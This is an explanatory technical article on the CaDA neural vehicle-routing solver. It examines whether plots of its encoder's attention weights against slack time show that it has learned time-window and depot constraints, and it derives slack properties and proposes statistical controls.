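# Attention maps as a test of whether a neural vehicle-routing solver has learned time-window and depot constraints

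## Vehicle routing, neural solvers and attention weights

The vehicle routing problem is to find the cheapest set of routes by which a fleet of vehicles can serve a given set of customers. George Dantzig and John Ramser first posed it in 1959, for petrol deliveries. It now has many variants, which differ in how much a vehicle can carry, when customers accept a visit and whether vehicles must return to the depot. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm finds the best routes for every large instance in reasonable time. Planners therefore rely mostly on heuristics, rules that give good routes but do not guarantee the best ones.

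Since 2015 researchers have also trained neural networks to supply such rules. Ba, Lin and colleagues count 344 methods of this kind in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026). Many of them build a vehicle's route one stop at a time, and "neural routing solver" here means a network that does so. Most of these networks are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. When a transformer processes a delivery problem, it computes attention weights, which are numbers for how much it uses information from each stop when processing another. Anyone with a copy of the network can extract and plot these weights.

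In *CaDA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied a solver of the same name, which handles 16 variants of the vehicle-routing problem. They plotted the attention weight between two customers against the time a vehicle would have to spare between them, and took the pattern as a sign that the model "successfully comprehends the time window constraint". How much such a plot can show depends on what the weights are, where in the solver they arise, and what counts as having learned a constraint.

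### The routing problems

The basic version is the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP). Node 0 is the depot, and nodes 1 to n are the customers. Each customer has a demand, such as a number of parcels, and all vehicles have the same capacity. Each vehicle leaves the depot, visits some customers and returns. A plan is feasible when every customer lies on exactly one route and no route's total demand exceeds the capacity. The solver should find the feasible plan with the smallest total travel cost. In the test problems of Li and colleagues, the nodes are random points in a unit square and the cost of a trip is the straight-line distance. Vehicles travel at speed 1, so distance and driving time are numerically equal.

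In a routing problem with time windows, each customer i has a window from e_i to l_i and a service time s_i, which the vehicle spends at the customer's location. A vehicle that arrives before e_i waits. The depot has a window from 0 to a horizon T, and every vehicle must be back by T. In *The VRP with Time Windows*, Cordeau, Desaulniers and colleagues (1999) distinguish hard windows, which no vehicle may miss, from soft ones, which a vehicle may miss for a penalty. CaDA uses hard windows.

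Papers differ on whether the time window limits when a vehicle arrives, starts service or finishes. Cordeau and colleagues require service to start by l_i, but Li and colleagues require the vehicle to finish by l_i. *Learning to Solve Vehicle Routing Problems with Time Windows through Joint Attention* (Falkner and Schmidt-Thieme, 2020) applies the window to the arrival time, and converts a deadline for finishing into one for arriving by subtracting the service time. The choice of rule makes a large difference on CaDA's data, where windows are 0.18 to 0.2 time units long and service takes 0.15 to 0.18. A vehicle that must finish inside the window has at most 0.05 time units in which to start service, whereas under Cordeau and colleagues' rule it can start at any time in the window.

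This two-customer example, with numbers in CaDA's ranges, illustrates the rules. Customer 1 is 0.4 from the depot, customer 2 is 0.3 from the depot, and the customers are 0.5 apart. Service takes 0.15 at each. Customer 1's time window is 0.5 to 0.7, and customer 2's is 1.2 to 1.4. The horizon is 4.6, and the vehicle can carry both orders.

| Route | Stop | Arrival | Service | Window | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
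| 0, 1, 2, 0 | customer 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 | in time |
| | customer 2 | 1.15 | 1.20 to 1.35 | 1.2 to 1.4 | in time |
| | depot | 1.65 | none | 0 to 4.6 | in time |
| 0, 2, 1, 0 | customer 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 to 1.35 | 1.2 to 1.4 | in time |
| | customer 1 | 1.85 | impossible | 0.5 to 0.7 | too late |

Both routes have length 1.2, so a solver that used only locations could not distinguish them. The time windows allow travel from 1 to 2 but not from 2 to 1. Every instance in CaDA's data has a feasible plan because the number of vehicles is unlimited and the windows always permit a trip from the depot to any one customer and back. In the example, two such trips have a total length of 1.4. With a fixed number of vehicles, even finding one feasible plan is NP-complete, as Cordeau and colleagues note.

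In the open-route variant, vehicles need not return to the depot, so total travel excludes the trip home. This can change which plan is best as well as its total travel. With closed routes, one vehicle serving both customers travels less (1.2) than two vehicles combined (1.4). With open routes, one vehicle travels 0.9, while two vehicles, each ending at its only customer, travel 0.7 combined.

### The encoder-decoder solver

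*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) introduced the Attention Model, from which CaDA and many other current solvers descend. Ba and colleagues list it as the first routing solver built as a transformer encoder and decoder. The encoder turns all the nodes into vectors, and the decoder uses these vectors to pick one stop at a time until every customer is on a route.

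The encoder starts with a few raw numbers per node, which for the CVRP are the two coordinates and the demand. *A Deep Learning Attention Model to Solve the Vehicle Routing Problem* (Rabecq and Chevrier, 2022) adapted the Attention Model to time windows by adding the start and end of the window, making five numbers. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a longer vector, with 128 numbers in CaDA. The vectors then pass through several layers, six in CaDA. In each layer, attention first adds information from the other nodes to each node's vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector they received, which preserves the node's own information. The encoder outputs one vector per node, which reflects that node's place in the whole problem.

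Not every neural solver divides the work this way. Ba and colleagues describe some designs with a light encoder and a heavy decoder, and others with only a decoder. Both kinds compute new node vectors at every step of the route. Their node-to-node weights therefore change at each step, and anyone who plots them has to say which step the plot comes from.

### The attention formula

Within an attention layer, three learned matrices turn each node's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of node i with the key of every node j and converts the results into shares:

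u_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

A_ij = exp(u_ij) / Σ_m exp(u_im)

Here q_i is the query of node i, k_j is the key of node j, d_k is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over all nodes m. The second line is the softmax function, which makes node i's weights positive with a sum of 1. The weights form a matrix A with a row and a column for each node. Row i holds the weights for node i, and A_ij is the share of its attention that goes to node j. Node i then receives the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is the value vector of node j.

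In the two-customer problem, suppose the keys have four entries, so √d_k is 2, and the products of customer 1's query with the keys of nodes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 2 and 4. Dividing by 2 gives the scores 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives customer 1's row of attention weights, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. So 9 per cent of customer 1's new information comes from the depot's value vector, 24 per cent from its own and 67 per cent from customer 2's.

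Raising one score in a row lowers the weights on all the other nodes. If the depot's score in this example rises from 0 to 2 while the other scores stay the same, the row becomes 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The weight on customer 2 falls by more than a third, although the match between customers 1 and 2 has not changed. A low weight can thus reflect a poor match with node j or a strong match with some other node. The matrix also need not be symmetric, since A_12 and A_21 come from different queries and keys. It could therefore reflect a time window that allows travel between two customers in only one direction.

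Each layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices, and then combines their outputs. CaDA has eight heads in each of its six layers. Its encoder has two branches. The global branch uses the softmax as above, and the other keeps only the largest weights in each row. For a problem with 50 customers and a depot, the global branch alone produces 48 matrices of 51 by 51 node-to-node weights, or about 125,000 numbers. From the second layer on, the vector of node j already contains information from other nodes, so a weight on j in a late layer does not necessarily reflect j's own time window or position.

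CaDA's encoder has an extra input vector, the constraint prompt, which indicates which constraints are active. Every node can also attend to this vector, so a full row has 52 entries in this example, and the 51 weights on nodes sum to slightly less than 1.

### Encoder attention and decoder attention

The matrices so far come from the encoder, which runs once per instance, before any route is built. The decoder has its own attention, which depends on the current state of the route. In CaDA, that state consists of the vector of the last stop, the vehicle's remaining capacity, the current time, the remaining permitted distance and a flag for open routes. The decoder forms one query from these, attends over the stops that are still possible, and compares the result with each candidate's vector to produce a score. It limits the scores to the range from −10 to 10, then applies a softmax to get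 a probability for each possible next stop. Kool and colleagues used a single query per step because full node-to-node attention at every step would take too much computation.

A map of encoder attention therefore does not show decoder attention. Once the vehicle in the example has served customer 1, the decoder gives that customer probability zero for the rest of the plan, but the encoder's weights on customer 1 do not change. Encoder weights do not depend on the vehicle's current time. A node may also attend to another node that is not the next stop, and a nearby customer competing for the same vehicle could matter just as much as the next stop. To connect encoder attention to the solver's choices, Li and colleagues assume that node pairs with higher attention scores are more likely to be neighbours in the finished route. They also use this premise to justify the design of CaDA's second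 branch. Any interpretation of an encoder map as showing the solver's choices relies on the same premise.

### The mask and the training signal

A feasibility mask is a hand-written rule that removes forbidden stops before the decoder chooses. It sets their scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into probability zero. For time windows, CaDA's mask removes a customer if the current time plus the travel time plus the service time would exceed l. After customer 2 in the example, the time is 1.35 and a visit to customer 1 would end at 2.0, so the mask removes customer 1. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, report that most neural solvers handle constraints this way, though for some problems computing the mask is NP-hard.

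The solver is trained by reinforcement learning, which needs no solved examples. It builds complete plans, and the reward for each is the negative of its total length, with no term for lateness. Training adjusts the solver's parameters to make the choices behind better-than-average plans more probable. CaDA takes the average over several attempts at the same instance, each with a different first customer. In the two-customer problem, the attempt that starts with customer 1 can continue to customer 2, for a reward of −1.2. The attempt that starts with customer 2 needs a second vehicle, and its reward is −1.4. The average is −1.3, so the update makes the move from 1 to 2 more probable.

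Solvers trained this way can perform well. On 1,000 test instances, each with 50 customers and time windows, CaDA's routes were on average 1.5 per cent longer than those of HGS-PyVRP, a strong conventional solver. This difference is called the optimality gap. CaDA took about two seconds to solve the whole set and HGS-PyVRP about ten minutes, although they ran on different kinds of processor.

### Four senses of having learned a constraint

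"Comprehends", the word that Li and colleagues chose, could mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is different.

A solver *obeys* a constraint if its output satisfies it. For time windows, this means that the finished routes serve every customer within the customer's window. Anyone can check this by comparing service times with the windows, without inspecting the network. A mask alone can make a solver obey a constraint.

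A solver *encodes* a constraint if its internal vectors carry the relevant information. For example, one can compute from the vectors of customers 1 and 2 that a vehicle going from 2 to 1 would arrive too late. The example uses a pair of customers because each customer's opening and closing times are raw inputs, so finding them in that customer's vector would be unsurprising. Whether a trip is too late depends on two time windows, a service time and a distance, and cannot be read from any single input.

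The solver *uses* a constraint if its decisions depend on the encoded information. In that case, if a researcher changes only the network's representation of customer 2's closing time, the solver's preference for the next stop shifts accordingly. A solver can encode a constraint without using it, because a vector can carry a quantity that doesn't affect any later computation.

It *generalises* if these things still hold on unfamiliar instances, for example if a solver trained on windows of length 0.2 still plans sensibly around windows of length 1, or with ten times as many customers. Good results on familiar data are weak evidence of this. Ba and colleagues' benchmark tests show why for a simpler problem, a single tour through all points without time windows. On 1,000 evenly scattered points, the neural solvers BQ and LEHD had gaps of 2.3 and 3.1 per cent, while random insertion, a simple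 heuristic that adds points in random order wherever they lengthen the tour least, had a gap of 13.1 per cent. On more varied benchmarks of 1,000 to 10,000 points, including national maps and circuit layouts, the gap for random insertion rose only to 15.3 per cent. The gaps for BQ and LEHD rose to 19.0 and 20.1 per cent, even though the average excluded instances they failed to solve.

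## Slack time and illegal edges: turning a constraint into a number for each edge

An attention matrix has an entry for each ordered pair of nodes, but a time window belongs to a single customer. Comparing the two requires a number for each pair that depends on both customers' windows. Li and colleagues use the time a vehicle would have to spare if it drove straight from one customer to the other. They call this surplus time, also known as slack. A move from one customer to another is a directed edge, so the edge from customer i to customer j has a different slack from the edge from j to i.

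### The slack formula

Suppose a vehicle serves customer i and then drives straight to customer j. It cannot start service at i before e_i, so it finishes there at e_i + s_i at the earliest. The drive takes d_ij, and service at j takes s_j. Under CaDA's rule the vehicle must finish at j by l_j, so the trip is possible only if

e_i + s_i + d_ij + s_j ≤ l_j

The slack is the right-hand side minus the left-hand side:

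P_ij = (l_j − e_i) − d_ij − (s_i + s_j)

Waiting for j to open cannot make the vehicle late as long as j's window is at least as long as the service time there, which is always true in CaDA's data.

For example, let i and j be 0.5 apart. Customer i has the window 1.00 to 1.19 and a service time of 0.16, and customer j has the window 2.00 to 2.19 and a service time of 0.17. Then

P_ij = (2.19 − 1.00) − 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.36

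P_ji = (1.19 − 2.00) − 0.5 − 0.33 = −1.64

A vehicle can go from i to j with 0.36 time units to spare. In the other direction it would finish 1.64 too late.

Li and colleagues call an edge with negative slack illegal. No feasible route can contain it, because the formula already assumes the earliest possible start at i, and any later start makes the vehicle later at j. Distances here are straight lines, so stopping elsewhere between i and j never brings the vehicle to j sooner. Negative slack therefore means that i cannot come anywhere before j on the same route.

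Slack of zero or more is weaker evidence, because earlier stops may delay the vehicle. If service at i starts x time units after e_i, the vehicle can still serve j on time only if x is at most P_ij. With a slack of 0.02 and a delay of 0.03, the edge is legal but the delayed vehicle cannot use it. In the example above, service at i can start no later than 1.03, so the delay is at most 0.03. This is less than the slack of 0.36, so any vehicle that serves i on time can also serve j on time.

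CaDA's feasibility mask checks the same inequality, but uses the vehicle's actual time instead of the earliest possible time. Slack does not depend on the state of a route, so it is suitable for comparison with encoder attention.

### Removing impossible arcs in operations research

Operations researchers have long used the sign of this kind of quantity to delete directed edges, which they call arcs, before solving. Many of their exact methods have a yes-or-no variable for each arc and vehicle, so keeping an arc that no feasible route can contain only enlarges the search. *Vehicle Routing with Time Windows* (Desrochers, Lenstra and colleagues, 1988) gives the condition for deleting the arc from i to j as e_i + t_ij > l_j, where t_ij is the travel time including service at i.

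A standard source for the rule is the survey by Cordeau and colleagues in Paolo Toth and Daniele Vigo's book *The Vehicle Routing Problem*. In the notation used here, they delete the arc from i to j if e_i + s_i + d_ij > l_j. The service time at j does not appear because they treat l_j as the latest time to start service. They also delete an arc if the two customers' demands together exceed a vehicle's capacity. Virtually all the methods in their survey begin by deleting infeasible arcs and narrowing the time windows.

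Both steps remain in use. *An exact algorithm for vehicle routing problems with temporal dependency constraints* (2026) narrows each window to the starting times that leave time for travel from the depot and back. This matters for slack because e_i is a misleading starting time if no vehicle can reach i by then. *The pickup and delivery problem with time windows and scheduling* (2025) covers fleets in which travel times differ between vehicles, and deletes an arc only if even the fastest vehicle would be late. It also tests longer paths, because an arc can pass the test for two stops and still be useless if no order of the related pickups and deliveries that includes it meets all the windows.

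CaDA's encoder does not receive a list of deleted arcs, and the softmax in its global branch gives every edge some weight, legal or not. If the encoder gives illegal edges less weight than legal ones, it must have learned to do so in training.

### CaDA's instance generator

How slack behaves depends on the data. With the horizon T at 4.6, Li and colleagues draw each service time s_i uniformly from 0.15 to 0.18 and each window length, written Δ_i here, uniformly from 0.18 to 0.20. They then set the window as follows, with y_i drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

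e_i^up = (T − s_i − Δ_i) / d_0i − 1

e_i = (1 + (e_i^up − 1) · y_i) · d_0i

l_i = e_i + Δ_i

Setting y_i to 0 and 1 gives the earliest and latest opening times. A customer's window opens no earlier than d_0i, when a vehicle driving straight from the depot could arrive, and no later than T − s_i − Δ_i − d_0i. For example, if a customer is at distance 0.4 from the depot and has a service time of 0.16 and a window length of 0.19, the window opens between 0.40 and 3.85.

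The sign of the slack is therefore an exact test in the basic time-window problem, where an edge is legal if and only if at least one feasible route contains it. If an edge has slack of zero or more, the route 0, i, j, 0 is feasible, because the vehicle can reach i by e_i, serve both customers on time and return before T. Both customers' demands fit in one vehicle, since each is at most 9 and a vehicle holds at least 40. With additional constraints, such as a limit on route length, a legal edge may not belong to any feasible route.

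### At least one illegal direction for every pair

The result below is a derivation from the formula and the generator's ranges, not a finding that Li and colleagues report. Adding the slacks for the two directions between i and j gives

P_ij + P_ji = Δ_i + Δ_j − 2d_ij − 2(s_i + s_j)

The opening times cancel out. In CaDA's data, the two window lengths add up to at most 0.40, and twice the customers' combined service time is at least 0.60. The sum is therefore at most −0.20, even for two customers at the same location. In the worked example it is 0.38 − 1.00 − 0.66 = −1.28, which matches 0.36 − 1.64.

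If two numbers have a negative sum, at least one of them is negative, so every pair of customers has at least one illegal direction. With 50 customers, at least 1,225 of the 2,450 ordered pairs are illegal.

The actual share is higher, because for some pairs neither direction is legal. Rearranging the slack formula gives

P_ij = (e_j − e_i) − d_ij − (s_i + s_j − Δ_j)

The last bracket lies between 0.10 and 0.18, so the edge from i to j is legal only if j opens later than i by at least the distance between them plus 0.10 to 0.18. Two random points in a unit square are 0.52 apart on average, which makes the average required gap about 0.66. For a customer at an average distance from the depot, opening times are spread over about 3.2 time units. Two random times in that range are less than 0.66 apart about 37 per cent of the time. Those pairs are illegal in both directions and the rest are illegal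 in one, so roughly two thirds of all ordered pairs are illegal. This estimate ignores differences in customers' distances from the depot.

The argument extends to loops of three or more customers. Each customer in a loop adds at most 0.20 to the total slack through its window and subtracts at least 0.30 through its service time, so every loop contains an illegal edge. Desrochers and colleagues suggest the absence of time-feasible loops as one definition of tight windows, but note that it is hard to verify. CaDA's data meets this definition by construction. All legal edges go from customers that open earlier to customers that open later.

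### Slack as waiting time

Another consequence of the same ranges concerns the size of the slack on a legal edge. Define the signed waiting time at j as its opening time minus the vehicle's earliest arrival from i:

W_ij = e_j − (e_i + s_i + d_ij)

If W_ij is positive, the vehicle waits that long for j to open. If it is negative, the vehicle arrives that long after the opening. Substituting l_j = e_j + Δ_j into the slack formula gives

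P_ij = W_ij + (Δ_j − s_j)

The term in brackets is the window length at j minus the service time there. In CaDA's data it lies between 0 and 0.05, so slack exceeds signed waiting time by at most 0.05. In the worked example, the vehicle reaches j at 1.66 and waits 0.34 until 2.00. The bracketed term is 0.19 − 0.17 = 0.02, so the slack is 0.36. On an edge with a slack of 3, the vehicle waits at least 2.95.

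An edge with negative slack is impossible, while one with large positive slack is possible but involves a long wait. Li and colleagues regard edges with long waits as wasteful, and expect low attention at both extremes of slack when they plot attention weights against it. However, CaDA's reward counts only distance, so it doesn't penalize waiting directly. Waiting matters only because the vehicle could have served other customers in that time, which might have saved another trip from the depot.

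High slack also goes with certain locations. Customer j closes no later than T − s_j − d_j0, and customer i opens no earlier than d_0i. Together with the minimum service times, these limits imply

P_ij ≤ 4.15 − (d_0i + d_ij + d_j0)

The bracket is the length of the route 0, i, j, 0, so an edge can have a slack of 3 only if this route is at most 1.15 long. Li and colleagues use a slack of 4 to illustrate a long wait, but that requires a route of at most 0.15, with both customers within 0.075 of the depot. Edges with very high slack therefore connect customers that are close to each other and to the depot. Attention weights could also vary with slack if the network responded only to distance or only to opening times.

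### The effect of the deadline rule

Li and colleagues tested CaDA on instances published with *RouteFinder* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2024), another solver for many routing variants. The *RouteFinder* generator uses the same ranges for windows and service times, but it treats l_j as the latest time to begin service, so its mask compares l_j with the vehicle's arrival time. The ranges fit this reading well, because the latest possible l_j leaves exactly enough time to start service at l_j, complete it and drive back to the depot by T.

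Under this rule the formula omits s_j, the service time at j, so every slack rises by that amount. The two slacks in the worked example become 0.53 and −1.48. An edge whose CaDA slack lies between −s_j and 0 is illegal under CaDA's rule but legal under this one. By the same rough estimate as before, this affects about 4 per cent of ordered pairs.

Both derived results still hold with small changes. The sum for the two directions becomes Δ_i + Δ_j − 2d_ij − (s_i + s_j), which is at most 0.10 − 2d_ij. Both directions can now be legal, but only for customers no more than 0.05 apart, and fewer than 1 in 100 random pairs are that close. Slack now equals the signed waiting time plus the full window length, which is always between 0.18 and 0.20, so slack is still roughly the signed waiting time, shifted up by about 0.19.

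### Wider windows

Both results depend on narrow windows. If two customers have the same window length Δ and service time s, both directions can be legal under CaDA's rule only if Δ is at least d_ij + 2s. For an average pair in CaDA's data, this minimum is about 0.85, more than four times the actual window length. The table repeats the worked example with both windows extended to a length of 2.00, so i closes at 3.00 and j at 4.00.

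| Window length | Edge | Earliest arrival | Signed wait | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | i to j | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 0.19 | j to i | 2.67 | −1.67 | −1.64 |
| 2.00 | i to j | 1.66 | 0.34 | 2.17 |
| 2.00 | j to i | 2.67 | −1.67 | 0.17 |

With wide windows, both directions are legal, and slack no longer approximates waiting time. The edge from i to j has a slack of 2.17 but a wait of only 0.34. Positive slack also becomes a weaker guide to whether a vehicle can use an edge. Service at j can start up to 1.83 after j opens, but the vehicle can continue to i only if service starts within the first 0.17. In CaDA's data, service can never start more than 0.05 after a customer opens, so if an edge has more slack than that, any vehicle that has served the edge's first customer on time can use it.

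The Solomon benchmark is a set of test problems that Marius Solomon published in 1987. According to Falkner and Schmidt-Thieme, the problems differ in the length of the horizon, the width of the time windows and the share of customers with a window, which is 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. A customer without a window can accept a visit at almost any time, so slack towards that customer is large whether or not the vehicle has to wait.

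Falkner and Schmidt-Thieme modelled their generator on one of these problems, with a horizon of 1,000, locations in a square of side 100 and a service time of 10. They drew each window length as 300 times the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and cut off windows that would end too late for a return to the depot. The average length is roughly 190. Under their arrival-time rule, the two slacks of an average pair add up to about 250, so many pairs can be legal in both directions. One direction is still impossible when the windows are far apart in time.

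Desrochers and colleagues measure this difference by dividing the average window width by the average travel time, including service. They expect timing to dominate location when the ratio is between 0 and 2 and describe a problem with a large ratio as almost pure routing. The ratio is about 0.28 for CaDA's data and about 3 for Falkner and Schmidt-Thieme's.

The relationship between attention and slack in CaDA's data may therefore look different on wider windows, even if the solver handles both widths equally well. Comparisons across window widths are uncommon. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* that researchers train and test most neural solvers at a single fixed constraint value. *RouteFinder* mentions Solomon-style windows as an alternative to its own generator.

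### The return edge to the depot

One can also compute slack for the edge from a customer i back to the depot. The depot closes at T and needs no service time, so

P_i0 = T − e_i − s_i − d_i0

This number is little help in testing whether a solver distinguishes open from closed routes. In CaDA's data, it is never below the length of i's window, so every return edge is legal when routes are closed. When routes are open, the deadline at T does not apply. The depot's closing time therefore never limits which customers a vehicle can serve in these instances.

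The closed and open variants differ in the cost of the return edge, which is d_i0 for closed routes and 0 for open ones. Li and colleagues instead say that the open variant has no return edge, because the depot is never a customer's next stop, and they use this to predict how much attention goes from customers to the depot. But in their decoding procedure, picking node 0 ends one vehicle's route and starts the next. By that description, the open variant still has a return edge with zero cost, and the solver must still decide after which customer to take it.

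Under either description, the depot property is the same for all customers in an instance, so a researcher has to compare open-route instances with closed-route ones. Slack takes up to 2,450 different values among 50 customers, which lets a researcher compare legal and illegal edges within a single instance.

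## Attention plotted against slack time

Half of the 16 problems that CaDA solves have time windows, and the constraint prompt indicates whether an instance has them. The main evidence in the time-window plot is the comparison between solvers with and without this prompt.

### The constraint prompt and the two branches

The prompt starts as a list of five numbers, one for each constraint: capacity, open routes, time windows, a limit on route length, and backhauls (customers who send goods to the depot). Each number is 1 if the constraint is active and 0 if it is not. Two learned linear maps, with a normalisation step between them, turn the list into a vector of 128 numbers, the same length as a node's vector.

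In each of the six layers of the global branch, the prompt supplies an additional key and value for every node's attention, and it attends to the nodes with its own query. The prompt starts out identical for all instances of the same problem but differs between them after the first layer.

The sparse branch has no prompt. For each node it keeps the k largest attention weights and sets the others to zero. Li and colleagues set k to half the number of customers, which is 25 on a 50-customer problem. Their printed formula then applies another softmax, which taken literally would make the zeros positive again, so the released code is worth checking before rebuilding the branch. They also tried putting the prompt in the sparse branch, but the routes were worse. They say this is because the top-k step can remove the prompt.

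At the end of each layer, the two branches exchange information. If G and S are the node vectors that the global and sparse branches have just computed, the outputs are

H_g = G + (S·W_s + b_s)

H_s = S + (G·W_g + b_g)

where the matrices W and the vectors b are learned. After the sixth layer, the decoder receives only the global branch's output. That output also contains information from the sparse branch, so one customer can affect another's final vector even if the global weight between them is close to zero.

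### The two versions of the paper and the ablation

Li and colleagues posted CaDA as a preprint on 30 November 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICML published it in July 2025. Both abstracts describe the same design and set of 16 problems. The later abstract changes "all the VRPs" to "all tested VRPs" in its claim of state-of-the-art results and adds a link to the code. Neither abstract mentions the attention plots. In the preprint's results, CaDA has the smallest gap of all the neural solvers on all 16 problems with 50 customers and on 13 of the 16 with 100.

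The preprint also reports an ablation, in which researchers remove one component and retrain the solver. The averages below are for all 16 problems with 50 customers.

| Solver | Average length | Average optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| CaDA | 11.513 | 1.714% |
| without the top-k step | 11.521 | 1.795% |
| without the prompt | 11.534 | 1.926% |

Removing either component made the gap larger on all 16 problems. The prompt therefore seems to help, although the table gives no spread over repeated training runs. The gain of 0.21 percentage points does not measure how well CaDA handles time windows, because half of the problems have none. The solver without the prompt still receives every customer's time window and service time as inputs, so it has the information it needs to learn the constraint.

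### How Li and colleagues made the plot

The procedure has four steps:

1. Select 100 time-window instances with 50 customers at random from the test set.
2. Run the encoder on each instance and collect the attention weights A_ij from all eight heads in all six global layers.
3. Calculate the slack P_ij for each pair of nodes and match it with the pair's 48 attention weights.
4. Plot weight against slack, with darker shading where there are more points.

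Each instance contributes 2,450 ordered pairs of customers, for a total of about 11.8 million points. Li and colleagues made one such plot for CaDA and one for the solver without the prompt.

The CaDA paper reports that, compared with the solver without the prompt, CaDA has fewer high attention weights where slack is negative and where it is above 3. It attributes the first difference to illegal edges and the second to long waits, and concludes that CaDA "more efficiently understands the problem constraints". It gives no numbers with the plot, such as the share of weights above a threshold at each level of slack.

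Training would plausibly make the encoder sensitive to time windows. The plans that HGS-PyVRP finds for 50 customers average 10.4 in length without time windows and 16.0 with them, so a solver that ignored timing would do badly. But several other things could produce the same pattern in the plot. The controls proposed below, which Li and colleagues do not report in the preprint, would help to separate these explanations.

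### Unequal numbers of edges

The shading depends on both how many edges have a given slack and how much attention they receive. The table gives rough estimates for pairs of customers, calculated from the instance generator.

| Slack | Share of ordered pairs | Pairs per instance |
|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 17% | 410 |
| −2 to −1 | 23% | 560 |
| −1 to 0 | 28% | 700 |
| 0 to 1 | 20% | 490 |
| 1 to 2 | 10% | 250 |
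| 2 to 3 | 2% | 50 |
| above 3 | 0.06% | 1 or 2 |

Suppose that slack has no effect on attention and that 1 per cent of weights are above 0.2 at every level of slack. With 48 weights per pair, an average instance would then have about 340 weights above 0.2 where slack is between −1 and 0, 24 where it is between 2 and 3, and less than one where it is above 3. The plot would show fewer high weights at high slack only because fewer pairs have high slack.

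This problem affects the two halves of the finding differently. The unequal numbers cannot explain a shortage of high weights at negative slack, because illegal edges are the most numerous and would tend to produce more high weights there. The unequal numbers also cancel out when two solvers are compared on the same instances, but the comparison at slack above 3 would then rest on only about 150 pairs of customers across all 100 instances.

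The region above 3 may also contain edges to and from the depot, as Li and colleagues do not state whether they left these out. By the same rough calculation, about eleven depot edges per instance have a slack above 3. If these were included, they would outnumber the customer pairs in that region by roughly seven to one, and the plot there would mostly show attention to and from the depot. A node's attention to itself could cause a similar problem near zero, because the formula gives each customer a slack of −0.18 to −0.10 towards itself.

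A better plot would include only pairs of different customers and show the mean weight in each slack bin:

mean weight in bin B = (sum of A_ij over pairs with P_ij in B) / (number of such pairs)

The share of weights above a threshold would be a useful second measure, since Li and colleagues' claim is about high weights. Resampling whole instances would give a better estimate of the uncertainty than resampling individual points. The 48 weights for one pair are not independent, and neither are the weights in one row, so treating 11.8 million points as separate observations would greatly understate the uncertainty.

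### Distance

Distance is part of the slack formula and probably also affects attention directly. The reward depends on distance in all 16 problems, so information about nearby customers is useful whether or not the problem has time windows.

Suppose customer j's time window opens 1.0 time units after customer i's. With average service times and window lengths, the slack from i to j is about 0.66 if the customers are 0.2 apart and about −0.14 if they are 1.0 apart. A head that responded only to distance would give more attention to the closer pair, so its plot would show less attention at negative slack even though the head used no information about time windows.

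At the high-slack end of the plot, distance has the opposite effect. Customers joined by an edge with slack above 3 are always close together, so a head that responded only to distance would tend to give these edges more weight than average. If CaDA gives them less, distance alone does not explain it.

One control is to compare edges of similar length. A researcher could take all edges between 0.30 and 0.35 long, calculate the mean attention weight on the legal and illegal ones, and repeat this for other length ranges. If the difference between legal and illegal edges disappears within these ranges, length explains it.

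### Comparing the two directions between the same customers

Comparing A_ij with A_ji is a stronger control. Both weights involve the same two customers, so distance and everything else that does not depend on direction are the same, but slack often changes sign. In CaDA's data, about 780 of the 1,225 customer pairs in an instance have one legal and one illegal direction. In the remaining pairs, both directions are illegal.

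For example, two customers might be 0.5 apart, with a slack of 0.36 from i to j and −1.64 from j to i. If A_ij is 0.06 and A_ji is 0.02, the legal direction has three times the weight of the illegal one. Distance cannot account for this ratio because it is the same in both directions. A researcher could average log(A_ij / A_ji) over all such pairs, separately for each head. An average near zero would mean that the head favors neither direction overall.

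The two weights come from different rows, which complicates the comparison. If Z_i is the sum of exponentials in row i, then

log(A_ij / A_ji) = (u_ij − u_ji) − (log Z_i − log Z_j)

The first bracket compares the scores between the two customers. The second depends on how strongly each of them matches all the other nodes.

In CaDA's data, every legal edge goes from a customer that opens earlier to one that opens later. A head that gave more weight to all late-opening customers would therefore favour the legal direction, even if it had no information about whether a vehicle could make the trip.

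The pairs with two illegal directions help show whether a head responds to more than opening times. Suppose the second customer opens 0.6 after the first in two pairs, but the customers are 0.3 apart in one pair and 0.7 apart in the other. The slack from the earlier to the later customer is about 0.16 in the first pair, so the edge is legal, and about −0.24 in the second, so the edge is illegal. A head that responds only to opening times should favour the later customer by a similar ratio in both pairs. If the ratio is consistently larger in pairs like the first, the head's attention also depends on whether the vehicle can arrive in time. Matching pairs on both customers' opening times, not just the difference, would also reduce the influence of the row totals.

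It is less clear which direction should have more attention in a good solver. Li and colleagues assume that attention is higher between nodes that are neighbours in the finished route. But if a vehicle goes from i to j, i is also a neighbour of j. Attention from j to i could help the encoder represent where the vehicle is likely to come from, even though the edge from j to i is illegal. Information about unreachable customers can be useful in the decoder too. In *Rethinking Constraint Awareness for Efficient State Embedding of Neural Routing Solver*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained shorter routes on familiar time-window problems when they let decoder attention include currently infeasible customers.

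A head may thus attend more strongly in the illegal direction because it specialises in previous stops, so researchers should look for a consistent difference in either direction. If they find none, the solver might still have learned the constraint, since the encoder could attend equally to previous and next stops while the decoder determines their order.

### Heads and layers

Pooling all 48 matrices can hide a head that responds strongly to slack. If 47 heads give every node a weight of 0.02, and one head gives illegal edges no weight and legal edges 0.06, the pooled means are about 0.0196 for illegal edges and 0.0208 for legal ones. The means differ by only about 6 per cent, although one head separates the two groups perfectly. A head that gives more weight to next stops and one that gives more weight to previous stops could also cancel each other out.

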